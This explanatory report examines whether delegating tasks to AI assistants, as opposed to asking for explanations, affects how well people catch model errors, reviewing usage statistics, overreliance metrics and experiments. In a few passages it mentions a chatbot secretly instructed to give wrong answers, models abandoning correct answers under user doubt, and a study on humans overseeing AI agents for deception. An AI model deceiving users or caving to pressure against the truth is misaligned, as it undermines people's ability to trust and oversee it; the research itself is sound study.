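# Directive and learning-oriented use of AI assistants, and whether the difference affects how well users catch model errors

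## What are directive and learning-oriented use?

AI assistants such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answer requests in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Directive use means giving an assistant a whole task and taking the result with little further exchange. Learning-oriented use means asking it for explanations, concepts or reasons in order to understand something. Assistants make mistakes, usually written as fluently as their correct answers, so it matters whether one style of use leaves people worse at noticing the mistakes.

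Suppose two programmers each need to convert a column of dates with a software library that neither has used before. The first types "write this function", pastes the answer into the program and moves on. The second asks how the library reads dates, then writes the function by hand. If the assistant wrongly treats 03/04/2026 as 3 April when the library reads it as 4 March, the first programmer gets a function that silently swaps days and months. The second gets a false explanation and may write the same bug by hand, with more confidence in it. Asking did at least raise the question of day and month order, which is a reason to expect the second programmer to notice the mistake. But the first could run the function on ten rows, see an April invoice filed under March, and fix the bug within a minute.

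### The five interaction types

Much of the data on how people use assistants comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its researchers use Claude to classify large samples of conversations, through a tool that gives them totals and keeps individual transcripts private. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sorts conversations into the five types that the series has used since. Two fall under "automation", where the assistant does the task with minimal human involvement, and three under "augmentation", where it works with the user.

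The table lists each type with an example. Its last two columns show shares of conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website, in February 2026. These figures come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report. "Longer-standing" users had signed up at least six months earlier.

| Type | Group | What the user does | Example | Newer users | Longer-standing users |
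|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task with minimal back-and-forth | Having a document put into Markdown format | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and reports back what went wrong | Pasting in error messages until a script runs | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines a result together with Claude | Drafting a marketing plan, then asking for concrete metrics | 24.5% | 28.2% |
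| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asking how neural networks work | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Asking whether a database query is sound | 4.4% | 5.6% |

Some of these labels are easy to misread. "Validation" means that the assistant checks the user's work, not that the user checks the assistant's. Feedback loops count as automation, but errors do come to light in them, because the computer reports the errors and the user passes them on to the assistant. "Learning" is broader than learning-oriented use. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, define it as asking for "information or explanations", which seems to include a user who only wants last night's score.

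The boundaries between categories are also blurry. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then asks for a more casual version, which looks much like task iteration.

The share of directive conversations has risen and fallen over time. Appel and colleagues found that it rose from 27% around the start of 2025 to 39% in August. Part of that rise may come from their switch to a newer Claude model as the classifier. When they reclassified the August sample with the older model, total automation was 45% instead of 49%, but directive use had still risen significantly.

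Anthropic (2026) reported in January that the directive share had fallen back to 32% by November 2025. The company thought the August figure had overshot a trend that was still towards more automation.

In the table, the share for February 2026 ranges from roughly 29% to 38%, depending on how long people had used Claude. The average was probably close to November's, since automation as a whole fell only from 45% to 44%. The gap between newer and longer-term users surprised Anthropic's researchers, who had suggested a year earlier that experienced people might delegate more. In the March report, Anthropic (2026) concluded instead that the most advanced users are more likely to iterate.

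All these figures describe chat. Users delegate more to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps of a task by themselves. According to Anthropic, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, compared with a single human prompt in Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

Claude has classified somewhere between a quarter and two fifths of its chats with users as directive. This classification describes only the conversations. As Handa and colleagues note, a chat log does not show whether someone later tested the code, edited the text or looked up the facts elsewhere. The programmer who pasted in the date function without checking it and the one who tried it on ten rows would leave identical transcripts.

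### Four behaviours that need separate names

People who praise "engaged" or "critical" use of AI tend to conflate several behaviors. Four of them need to be considered separately here, because a user can do any one without the others.

Iteration is building on earlier turns to refine a result. Someone might improve a cover letter over six rounds, asking the assistant to make it shorter, make it warmer and mention the move to Lisbon, without ever wondering whether the assistant invented the award it credits to the employer. The invented award would then still be in the final letter.

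Questioning is asking the assistant to justify an answer, or telling it that the answer may be wrong. For example, a person might get a tax deadline from the assistant, type "are you sure?" and close the window after reading a yes. That person has questioned the answer without refining anything or consulting another source.

Users who want to learn can still trust an answer completely. A student who asks how vaccines produce immunity, reads the reply carefully and believes all of it would accept a false mechanism as readily as a true one. Users who delegate can also feel that they are learning. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their sessions. Overall, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and the share was about the same among heavy and light delegators. These are self-reports, and Anthropic's researchers note that skills can erode while someone reports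 learning more.

Independent verification means checking an output against something other than the assistant, such as a source, a test, or one's own knowledge. An accountant who has an assistant total forty invoices and then adds them up in a spreadsheet has verified the result. That conversation would count as directive in the Economic Index, and it is the only one of these four examples in which the user is at all likely to discover a mistake.

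The five interaction types therefore cannot stand in for the four behaviours. Task iteration roughly matches iteration, and learning roughly matches seeking to learn. Questioning has no category of its own, and independent verification mostly happens outside the chat window. (Anthropic's separate AI Fluency Index looks at specific user behaviours instead of whole conversations.)

"Directive use" describes the user's request, but some studies also apply the word "directive" to the assistant's reply. They call an assistant directive when it gives an answer or a recommendation instead of offering hints or asking the user questions. Results about one sense do not carry over to the other, because a request and its reply can differ. For example, a student who sincerely asks why a proof works and gets the finished proof back is making learning-oriented use of a directive assistant.

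### What kinds of error users meet, and how often

In this report, a model error is any output that is wrong, invented or materially incomplete. A total can be off by one. A legal memo can cite a court case that does not exist, which is a hallucination, meaning that the model states something made up as fact. A contract summary can be accurate in every sentence but leave out the termination fee. A reader can catch the wrong total by recounting and the invented case by searching for it, but nothing in the summary shows that the fee is missing.

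How often current models make mistakes depends heavily on what people ask them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's top model in the test, scored 97.8%, or about one wrong answer in 45. Cheaper and faster models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 83.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 68.7%.

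Kelly and colleagues also measured consistency. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers. The top five models averaged 85.8%.

These error rates don't represent everyday use. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it, which raises the rates. They also gave the models no search or other tools. They ran most of the models at their highest reasoning effort, which lowers the rates compared with a quick default setting. On the mathematical and rule-following questions, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the sixteen-in-a-row standard 97.5% of the time at high effort and 55.1% at low effort.

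Data from ordinary use are available, but they measure error more loosely. Business Data Solutions reports that, in the February 2026 sample, Claude judged 66.7% of newer users' conversations successful, compared with 73.1% of longer-standing users'. An unsuccessful conversation need not contain a false statement, and a successful one may contain an error that neither the user nor the classifier noticed, so the remaining 27% to 33% is not a rate of wrong answers. The figures do suggest that users routinely have unsuccessful conversations, even if outright error on easy questions has become rare in the best models.

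The wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected help show which errors a user could catch. About 73% were failures of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, so it would look plausible at a glance. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. Smaller models also made mistakes when carrying out simple text procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the response reached the correct result and then stated a different one at the end. A user would have had a fair chance of spotting that by reading the working, but no chance from the last line alone.

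Warnings from the model were uncommon. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Even the 39% may be a poor signal of error, because the researchers did not label hedging in correct answers, and hedging that is just as common in correct answers would not help users spot wrong ones.

Repeating a question helps users catch some errors but not others. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered 68.7% of questions correctly on one try and 83.6% correctly at least once in four tries, so a user who repeated a question would often see the answers disagree and have reason to check them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure rose only from 97.8% to 97.9%. When it gets a question wrong, it does so on nearly every try, so repeating the question would seem to confirm the wrong answer.

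An assistant from a different company is also a less independent check than it seems. Within a family of related questions, the models' failures tended to fall on the same question. For example, 15 of the 18 models failed one spatial puzzle but had little trouble with the other three in its family.

Users also make mistakes. On the 136 original questions behind the final families, people working with pen and paper were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' scores on the full set. A person who disagrees with a strong model about something simple may well be the one who is wrong. Suspicion therefore carries a real risk of underreliance, which means rejecting or needlessly redoing a correct output.

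### Two versions of the claim

The idea that directive users miss more errors can mean two things.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that directive use causes people to miss errors. If the same person did the same task with the same faulty output, they would be more likely to identify the fault when using the assistant in a learning-oriented way than in a directive way. The weak version is only that the two are correlated, so that people who mostly delegate catch a smaller share of the errors they are shown, for whatever reason.

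The weak claim could easily be true without the strong one. People in a hurry tend both to delegate and to overlook things. Newcomers to a subject may delegate because they can't do the task themselves, and then lack the knowledge to judge the result. Slowing such people down by having them ask for explanations might do little to help them catch errors.

The reverse combination gets less attention but seems just as possible. Experts may delegate freely because they can judge a result quickly. If so, directive users as a group might catch as many errors as learning-oriented users, even though each of them would have caught more by engaging further. A survey or a set of chat logs would then show no association between type of use and catching errors, but the strong claim would still be true.

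Anthropic's figures on experience show how hard the two are to separate. Longer-standing users are less directive, and Claude rated their conversations successful more often, by about 5 percentage points. The difference shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared users within the same narrow task, then rose to about 4 when it also held the model, type of use and country fixed. Its researchers still could not rule out that early adopters were already more technical, or that people who got poor results had left. Success is also far easier to observe than whether a user noticed an error, because someone who spots an invented citation and deletes it without comment leaves no trace in the log.

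Testing the strong claim requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to a style of use and gives them all the same errors to find. Even then, the effects of the four behaviours would be hard to separate. If the learning-oriented group is told to ask for reasons, challenge the answers and look things up, and it catches more errors, looking things up may explain the whole difference. The practical advice would then be to check the output, which directive users can do just as well.

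## How do researchers measure whether people catch AI errors?

Researchers usually test whether people notice an AI system's mistakes by giving them outputs already known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they accept. The basic design comes from older psychology experiments on advice, in which a "judge" makes a decision after hearing from an "advisor". In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) adapted it to measure reliance on AI.

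### The standard experiment

Suppose researchers ask a participant which of two cities has more people. The participant first answers alone, then sees an AI's answer and gives a final answer, which may differ from the first. This repeats over a series of questions, and the AI is wrong on some of them. For each question, the researchers record the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer.

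As Schemmer and colleagues point out, without a person's first answer, researchers can't tell whether a wrong final answer means that the AI talked the person out of a correct one or that the person could never have solved the problem. Most researchers now collect a first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used this two-step procedure. Twenty of the 22 also relied on laypeople or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI system instead of a real one.

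The same design works with a chatbot. In an experiment from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students answered a question, discussed it with an assistant that argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and then answered again. One group read a single message from the assistant, labelled as a hint, instead of having a conversation. The researchers excluded 17 people who reported consulting external sources. That makes sense if the aim is to isolate the effect of the conversation, but it removes independent verification, so the experiment can't show how often people would catch errors if they could use a search engine.

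People can't write a "first answer" to a 500-word report in a few seconds, so for longer outputs researchers plant errors in the text instead. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft that an AI model had produced beforehand. Three of the plans contained one planted error each, which carried over into the draft, and the other two were clean. For example, the plan for tidying up the minutes of a council meeting lacked an essential step. Participants rated how ready the output was and wrote feedback on it, and the researchers checked the feedback against the list of planted errors. Missing a planted error counted as overreliance, and wrongly rejecting a clean output counted as underreliance.

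Everyone in that experiment saw the same errors, which makes the groups comparable. But three in five outputs were faulty, far more than in ordinary use, and participants knew that good feedback could earn them a bonus. Both features probably make people check more carefully than they would at work, so catch rates from experiments like this one may well be too high.

The two-step design also complicates a comparison of directive and learning-oriented use, because it changes how directive users work. They have to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which may make them more critical.

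Asking people how much they rely on AI is a poor substitute for observing them, though it takes fewer resources. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 paper, self-reported reliance correlated only moderately with how often people followed the AI's advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. Conversation logs and knowledge quizzes are also indirect measures, since neither counts the errors a person caught.

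### Two ways to count overreliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) write that people should adhere to AI recommendations "if and only if these recommendations are correct". Researchers disagree about which departures from this ideal to count.

Under the broad definition, overreliance is the share of all wrong outputs that the person accepted. The narrow definition, which follows Schemmer and colleagues, counts only the wrong outputs on which the person was right at first, and measures how often they gave up the right answer. Similarly, the broad rate of underreliance is the share of all correct outputs that the person rejected, while the narrow rate covers only those on which the person was wrong at first.

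The table shows how each definition treats the eight possible combinations, based on the comparison by Raees and Papangelis.

| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |
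| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate | Not counted |

Suppose someone sees 20 wrong outputs. They are right at first on 12 of them but abandon the right answer on 3. They are wrong at first on the other 8 and stay wrong on 7. Their broad overreliance rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, while their narrow rate is 3 out of 12, or 25%.

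Ten of the 22 studies in the review used the broad definition, and ten used the narrow one. The other two used a third scheme, which sorts all eight cases by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the decision.

The narrow definition is better for deciding whether the AI did any damage, because the AI can hardly have misled someone who would have got the answer wrong anyway. But researchers can learn little from it about people who don't know the subject, who may have the strongest reason to delegate. These people are seldom right at first, so the definition excludes most of their cases.

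A trivia tournament shows how much the two definitions can differ. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) had teams of experienced quiz players agree on an answer, look at suggestions from two AI teammates, and then give a final answer. Teams switched from a correct answer to a wrong AI one in only 1.7% of the cases where they were right at first, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped.

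The 1.7% figure misses most of the AI errors these teams accepted. In about half of all cases, they had no initial answer or weren't confident in it, and they then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was correct in 73.4% of those cases, so roughly one decision in eight ended with the team adopting a wrong AI answer. This is reasonable in a quiz, where a doubtful guess is better than a blank, but it would be a serious problem in a legal brief.

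Researchers need to report both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to correct advice when the explanation included examples than when it listed the important features of a case. But compared with no explanation, examples also made people worse at keeping a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Measuring only one of these effects would have made the examples look clearly helpful or clearly harmful.

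### Separating suspicion from skill

A person can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting every answer. Researchers can account for this with signal detection theory, which separately measures how well someone distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and how readily they call an answer wrong.

Take two invented users who each review 100 outputs, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
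|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 50% | 10% | 1.28 |
| More suspicious user | 15 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 75% | 30% | 1.20 |

The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), measures the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The theory assumes that every output gives the reader some amount of doubt, that wrong outputs produce more doubt on average, and that the reader rejects an output once the doubt passes a personal threshold. If doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of output, d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

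d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) is 0. z(10%) is −1.28, so the first user's d′ is 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28. For the second user, z(75%) is 0.67 and z(30%) is −0.52, which gives a d′ of 1.20. A d′ of zero means the person rejects right and wrong outputs equally often.

So the second user catches half as many errors again but is no better at telling right from wrong. If the first user simply became more suspicious, to the point of rejecting 30% of the correct outputs, the theory predicts a catch rate of about 78%. (The second user isn't really worse, either. With only 20 wrong outputs, each d′ has a standard error of about 0.34, so a gap of 0.08 means nothing.)

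Being suspicious can still be worthwhile. The second user catches five more errors but needlessly rejects 16 more correct outputs. That is better overall if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as redoing a correct output, which might be true for a drug dose but isn't for a birthday message.

When researchers compare directive and learning-oriented users, they may find that people who ask more questions reject more wrong outputs. Those people may understand the material better, or they may just be more doubtful about everything. Only the false alarm rate, which is how often people reject correct outputs, can separate the two explanations, and many studies don't report it in a usable form. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of how people respond to AI mistakes, lists a quiz experiment that mixed invented chatbot answers with correct ones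 and used signal detection to measure both sensitivity and bias.

An overall score can also rise when people aren't catching more errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised "appropriate reliance" by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. This measure credits people for following right advice and for overriding wrong advice. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. People seem to have followed the advice somewhat more often, whether it was right or wrong, which raises the score as long as most of the advice is right.

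### From catching errors to the errors that remain

A user ultimately cares about how many mistakes end up in the finished work. That depends on three things, which a simple formula puts together:

S = e(1 − vd)

S is the share of outputs that contain errors the user doesn't catch. It depends on the model's error rate (e), the chance that the user checks an output (v), and the chance that a check exposes an error (d, which is unrelated to d′). Users catch a fraction vd of the errors and miss the rest, so S = e(1 − vd).

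Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and the user checks 20% of its outputs and catches 60% of the errors in them. Then S = 0.10 × (1 − 0.12) = 8.8%, so the user has removed 12% of the errors. Even if the user caught every error in the outputs they checked, S would only fall to 8.0%, because the other 80% of outputs would still go unchecked.

If a longer, more inquisitive exchange leads the user to check 50% of outputs, S falls to 7.0%. But the exchange might also make the model's answers worse, for instance if the model gives up a correct answer when the user expresses doubt. If e rises to 13%, S becomes 0.13 × (1 − 0.30) = 9.1%, so the user ends up with more uncaught errors than at the start, even though they catch a much larger share of errors. S returns to its original value when e is about 12.6%.

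Different user behaviours affect these three quantities differently. Independent verification affects v and d. Iteration may change e without changing v or d. Questioning the assistant counts as a check, but d may be close to zero if the model repeats its mistake. Learning might raise d by giving the user enough knowledge to recognise an error on sight.

Users tend to check outputs that look odd, so v in the formula should strictly be the chance that a user checks an output that is wrong. Fluent mistakes will lower that chance. The formula also does not count the new errors people create when they "correct" something that was right.

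Counting changed answers also works only if people act on the errors they find, and they often don't. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs, giving a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, against 17% of cases where the AI was right. Experts who noticed a problem with the AI's rating often left their own unchanged. That was a failure only if their own rating needed changing, but either way, counting changed answers would have missed much of their scepticism.

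Few experiments observe checking directly. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes a model in which checking is a separate step from the judgement that follows. The model therefore predicts that people who come to see an assistant as less reliable will start checking it more. If they rate it lower and still don't check it more, that part of the model is wrong.

### A large study in which the average hid the change

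*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) is the clearest recent example of why averages are not enough. Sampura Research led the study with researchers from the University of California, Berkeley. Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute each contributed one author. To test whether people with AI help can oversee other AI systems, the researchers collected 3,957 questions of the kind an overseer might face, such as whether a message from an AI agent is deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction.

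The 416 participants, recruited online, made 35,613 judgements, or three people per question in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without help. In the second, called Top-N, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence level. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into subtasks, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The researchers took the most common of the three people's answers as the answer of a "committee".

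Committees' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the questions Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with Top-N. On the questions Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with subtasks.

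Out of every 100 questions, Sonnet alone got about 65 right and 35 wrong. When committees saw Sonnet's candidate answers (Top-N), they gained about five correct answers among the 65 and lost between five and six among the 35, compared with working without help. Their total hardly changed, but they became much less useful as a check on the model. They were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions without help, and on about 7% with Top-N.

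People working without AI help answered 36.7% of these questions correctly, compared with 20.6% for people with AI help, a net loss of more than two fifths of the correct answers. This drop is not quite a fall in the catch rate, because the people without help saw no AI answer to catch. It is close to narrow overreliance, except that different people supplied the "first" answers. The questions also count as "model-wrong" because of what the model answered when working alone, which was not always what participants saw.

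When all eight sets of questions were weighted equally, individual participants' accuracy on questions the model got wrong was 12.6 points lower with Top-N (95% interval 9.3 to 15.8) and 10.8 points lower with subtasks (8.0 to 13.7). Voting by committee therefore does not explain the result.

Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate online studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so they describe the comparison as observational. The groups may have differed in ways that affected their answers. On one set of factual questions, where Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, the assistant had no search tool but the benchmark model did, and nobody knows how many participants looked things up themselves. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers chose sets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The overall pattern is still plausible, but the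 size of the drop may differ in everyday use.

The researchers also describe two data errors that distorted their results until they fixed them. On the factual questions, the no-help condition mistakenly included older responses, so about seven people voted on each question there, compared with about three in the other conditions. Larger groups vote more accurately, and this alone reversed the apparent effect of AI help. On a set of questions about different cultures, the software discarded 25.8% of the no-help answers because of how people typed them, but almost none of the subtask answers. This produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on those questions.

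One case gives some idea of how people lost their correct answers. An AI trading agent bought shares after an insider tip and then mentioned the tip in its report to its manager. The correct label was "not deceptive", and all three people working without help chose it. The three who saw Sonnet's candidate answers, one for each label, all chose "deceptive" and were less confident on average than the first three. Offering alternatives generally did not help much. On the deception questions this case came from, when Sonnet's top candidate was wrong and another was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time.

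The subtask condition is more relevant to learning-oriented use because it was meant to involve people in the problem step by step. But on the questions about cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none open. People went through more steps than they would have with a single answer, but they mostly reviewed the model's work.

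## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI, and why?

In experiments published in 2026, people accepted from under 2% to about 80% of the wrong AI answers that researchers counted. The researchers did not ask anyone to delegate, question or learn, so the results show what people do without such instructions. Much of the variation comes from differences in who took part, what they stood to lose, and which cases the researchers included.

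### When people could have said "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to answers from an AI model, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that few people would have written about online, because a model is likely to invent answers about them. Step 3.5 Flash got them wrong almost every time.

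In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with recorded wrong answers, and the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, participants who automatically saw a wrong answer beside every question responded "don't know" 1% of the time, compared with 35% for those without AI, which suggests that people can be swayed by answers they didn't request.

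Participants with AI were also less accurate. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for participants without AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, participants with AI rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for those without it.

In the fourth experiment, participants without AI or payment declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and 87% wrong. Of the 47-point increase in wrong answers, 30 points came from fewer declined questions and 17 from fewer correct answers. Only the 17 points would count as overreliance under the narrow definition, which covers only people who would have answered correctly without AI.

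Participants in Marcoccia and colleagues' study could reasonably expect a chatbot to know more about films than they did. The researchers argue that people can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was usually wrong, but the study was designed that way and participants had no way of knowing it. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the other five. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" responses disappear to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Their results still show that few people could tell from the answers themselves that the model was making things up.

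### Cognitive surrender

Thinking harder is of limited use for recalling a fact such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, but people can check the puzzles used in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) by reasoning. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents.

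In their first experiment, 359 people each solved seven such puzzles in a laboratory. About a third worked alone, while the others could open a chat with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short justification.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chat solved 71.0% of the puzzles when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones, compared with 45.8% for people who worked alone. People with access were also more confident in their answers than people working alone (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

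Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish this from using a tool, such as a calculator, for one part of a task.

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give on these puzzles, so some participants would probably have given them anyway. Participants also chose when to open the chat, presumably on puzzles they found difficult. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, a net loss of about three in ten correct answers even though participants left the chat closed on nearly half of the puzzles.

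Participants had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers and 7.3% of the right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid half of them 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group still accepted most of the wrong answers, but it rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% in the control group. It also rejected fewer right answers (7.8% against 12.4%), so it was better at judging the answers and not just more suspicious. Its d′ was about 1.2, against about 0.3 for the control group. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which must have made it fairly obvious that the chatbot was often wrong.

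### Teachers and harsh grades

Professionals might do better when they review work in their own field. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a checklist that showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some saw four correct answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, and others saw one, which deserved 2. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked them for their own mark.

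When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, compared with 1.58 points for those who thought it came from an AI. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, it is 0.30 points, or 22%, which is the figure the researchers report. When the mark was too lenient, they found no clear difference between the two groups.

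The AI label made teachers worse at correcting harsh marks, but only by a fraction of a point on a ten-point scale. A teacher who left the harsh mark unchanged would have been 3 points out, and teachers were nearly 1.5 points out even when they believed a colleague had given the mark. Most of the error they left in place therefore had nothing to do with AI. They seem to have stuck too closely to whatever mark they were given, even though they only had to count the ticks on a checklist.

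The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the research, presents this as evidence that the keenest adopters are the least likely to catch errors. Goulas and colleagues are more careful, noting that the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for their comparison groups.

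### Why were the quiz teams so rarely misled?

Gor and colleagues' study of quiz teams seems to contradict these findings. It found rates of only 1.7% for overreliance and 3.9% for underreliance, both on the narrow definition.

One reason is that these teams rarely faced disagreement from both of their AI teammates. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right at first, at least one AI teammate agreed, and the teams switched to a wrong answer in 0.5% of those cases. In the other 62 cases, neither AI agreed, and the teams gave up their correct answer in eight (12.9%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. Even 23% is far below 80%, but the 12.9% figure is fairer to compare with experiments in which the AI contradicted people.

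An AI's agreement could mislead teams. When a team was wrong and one AI made the same mistake, the team rejected the other AI's correct answer in 20 of 31 cases (64.5%).

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) also found low rates when it compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The public's 9% is 143 out of 1,592, which is the whole sample. If some of those people received correct advice, the rate among those who saw incorrect advice must be higher. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

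| Experiment | Participants | Wrong advice followed | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gor and colleagues | Quiz teams | 1.7% | Team was right at first |
| Gor and colleagues | Quiz teams | 12.9% | Team was right at first and neither AI agreed |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | West Point cadets | 3.9% | Apparently all trials |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | General public | 9.0% | Apparently all trials |
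| Shaw and Nave | Laboratory participants | 79.8% | Participant opened the chat |

The denominators of these percentages are too different to rank the groups by them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a more comparable measure, which counts only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. This excludes the easy cases where the AI confirmed a right answer and the cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI.

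Real differences between the studies remain after accounting for how each study counted. The quiz players were experienced competitors who often knew the answer, and in trivia people can be certain of what they know. They were competing for points and saw how their AI teammates performed over many questions. When the two AIs disagreed, the teams' success rate at picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

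Expertise alone can't explain the gap, though, because the Greek teachers were experts too. The quiz teams had to agree on an answer before they saw the AI's, while the teachers saw the wrong mark before giving their own. Shaw and Nave's participants could also open the chat before thinking about the puzzle. Having a firm answer of one's own seems to matter a great deal. Quiz teams that had no answer, or doubted theirs, nearly always took the AI's.

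### Do people become more careful after seeing errors?

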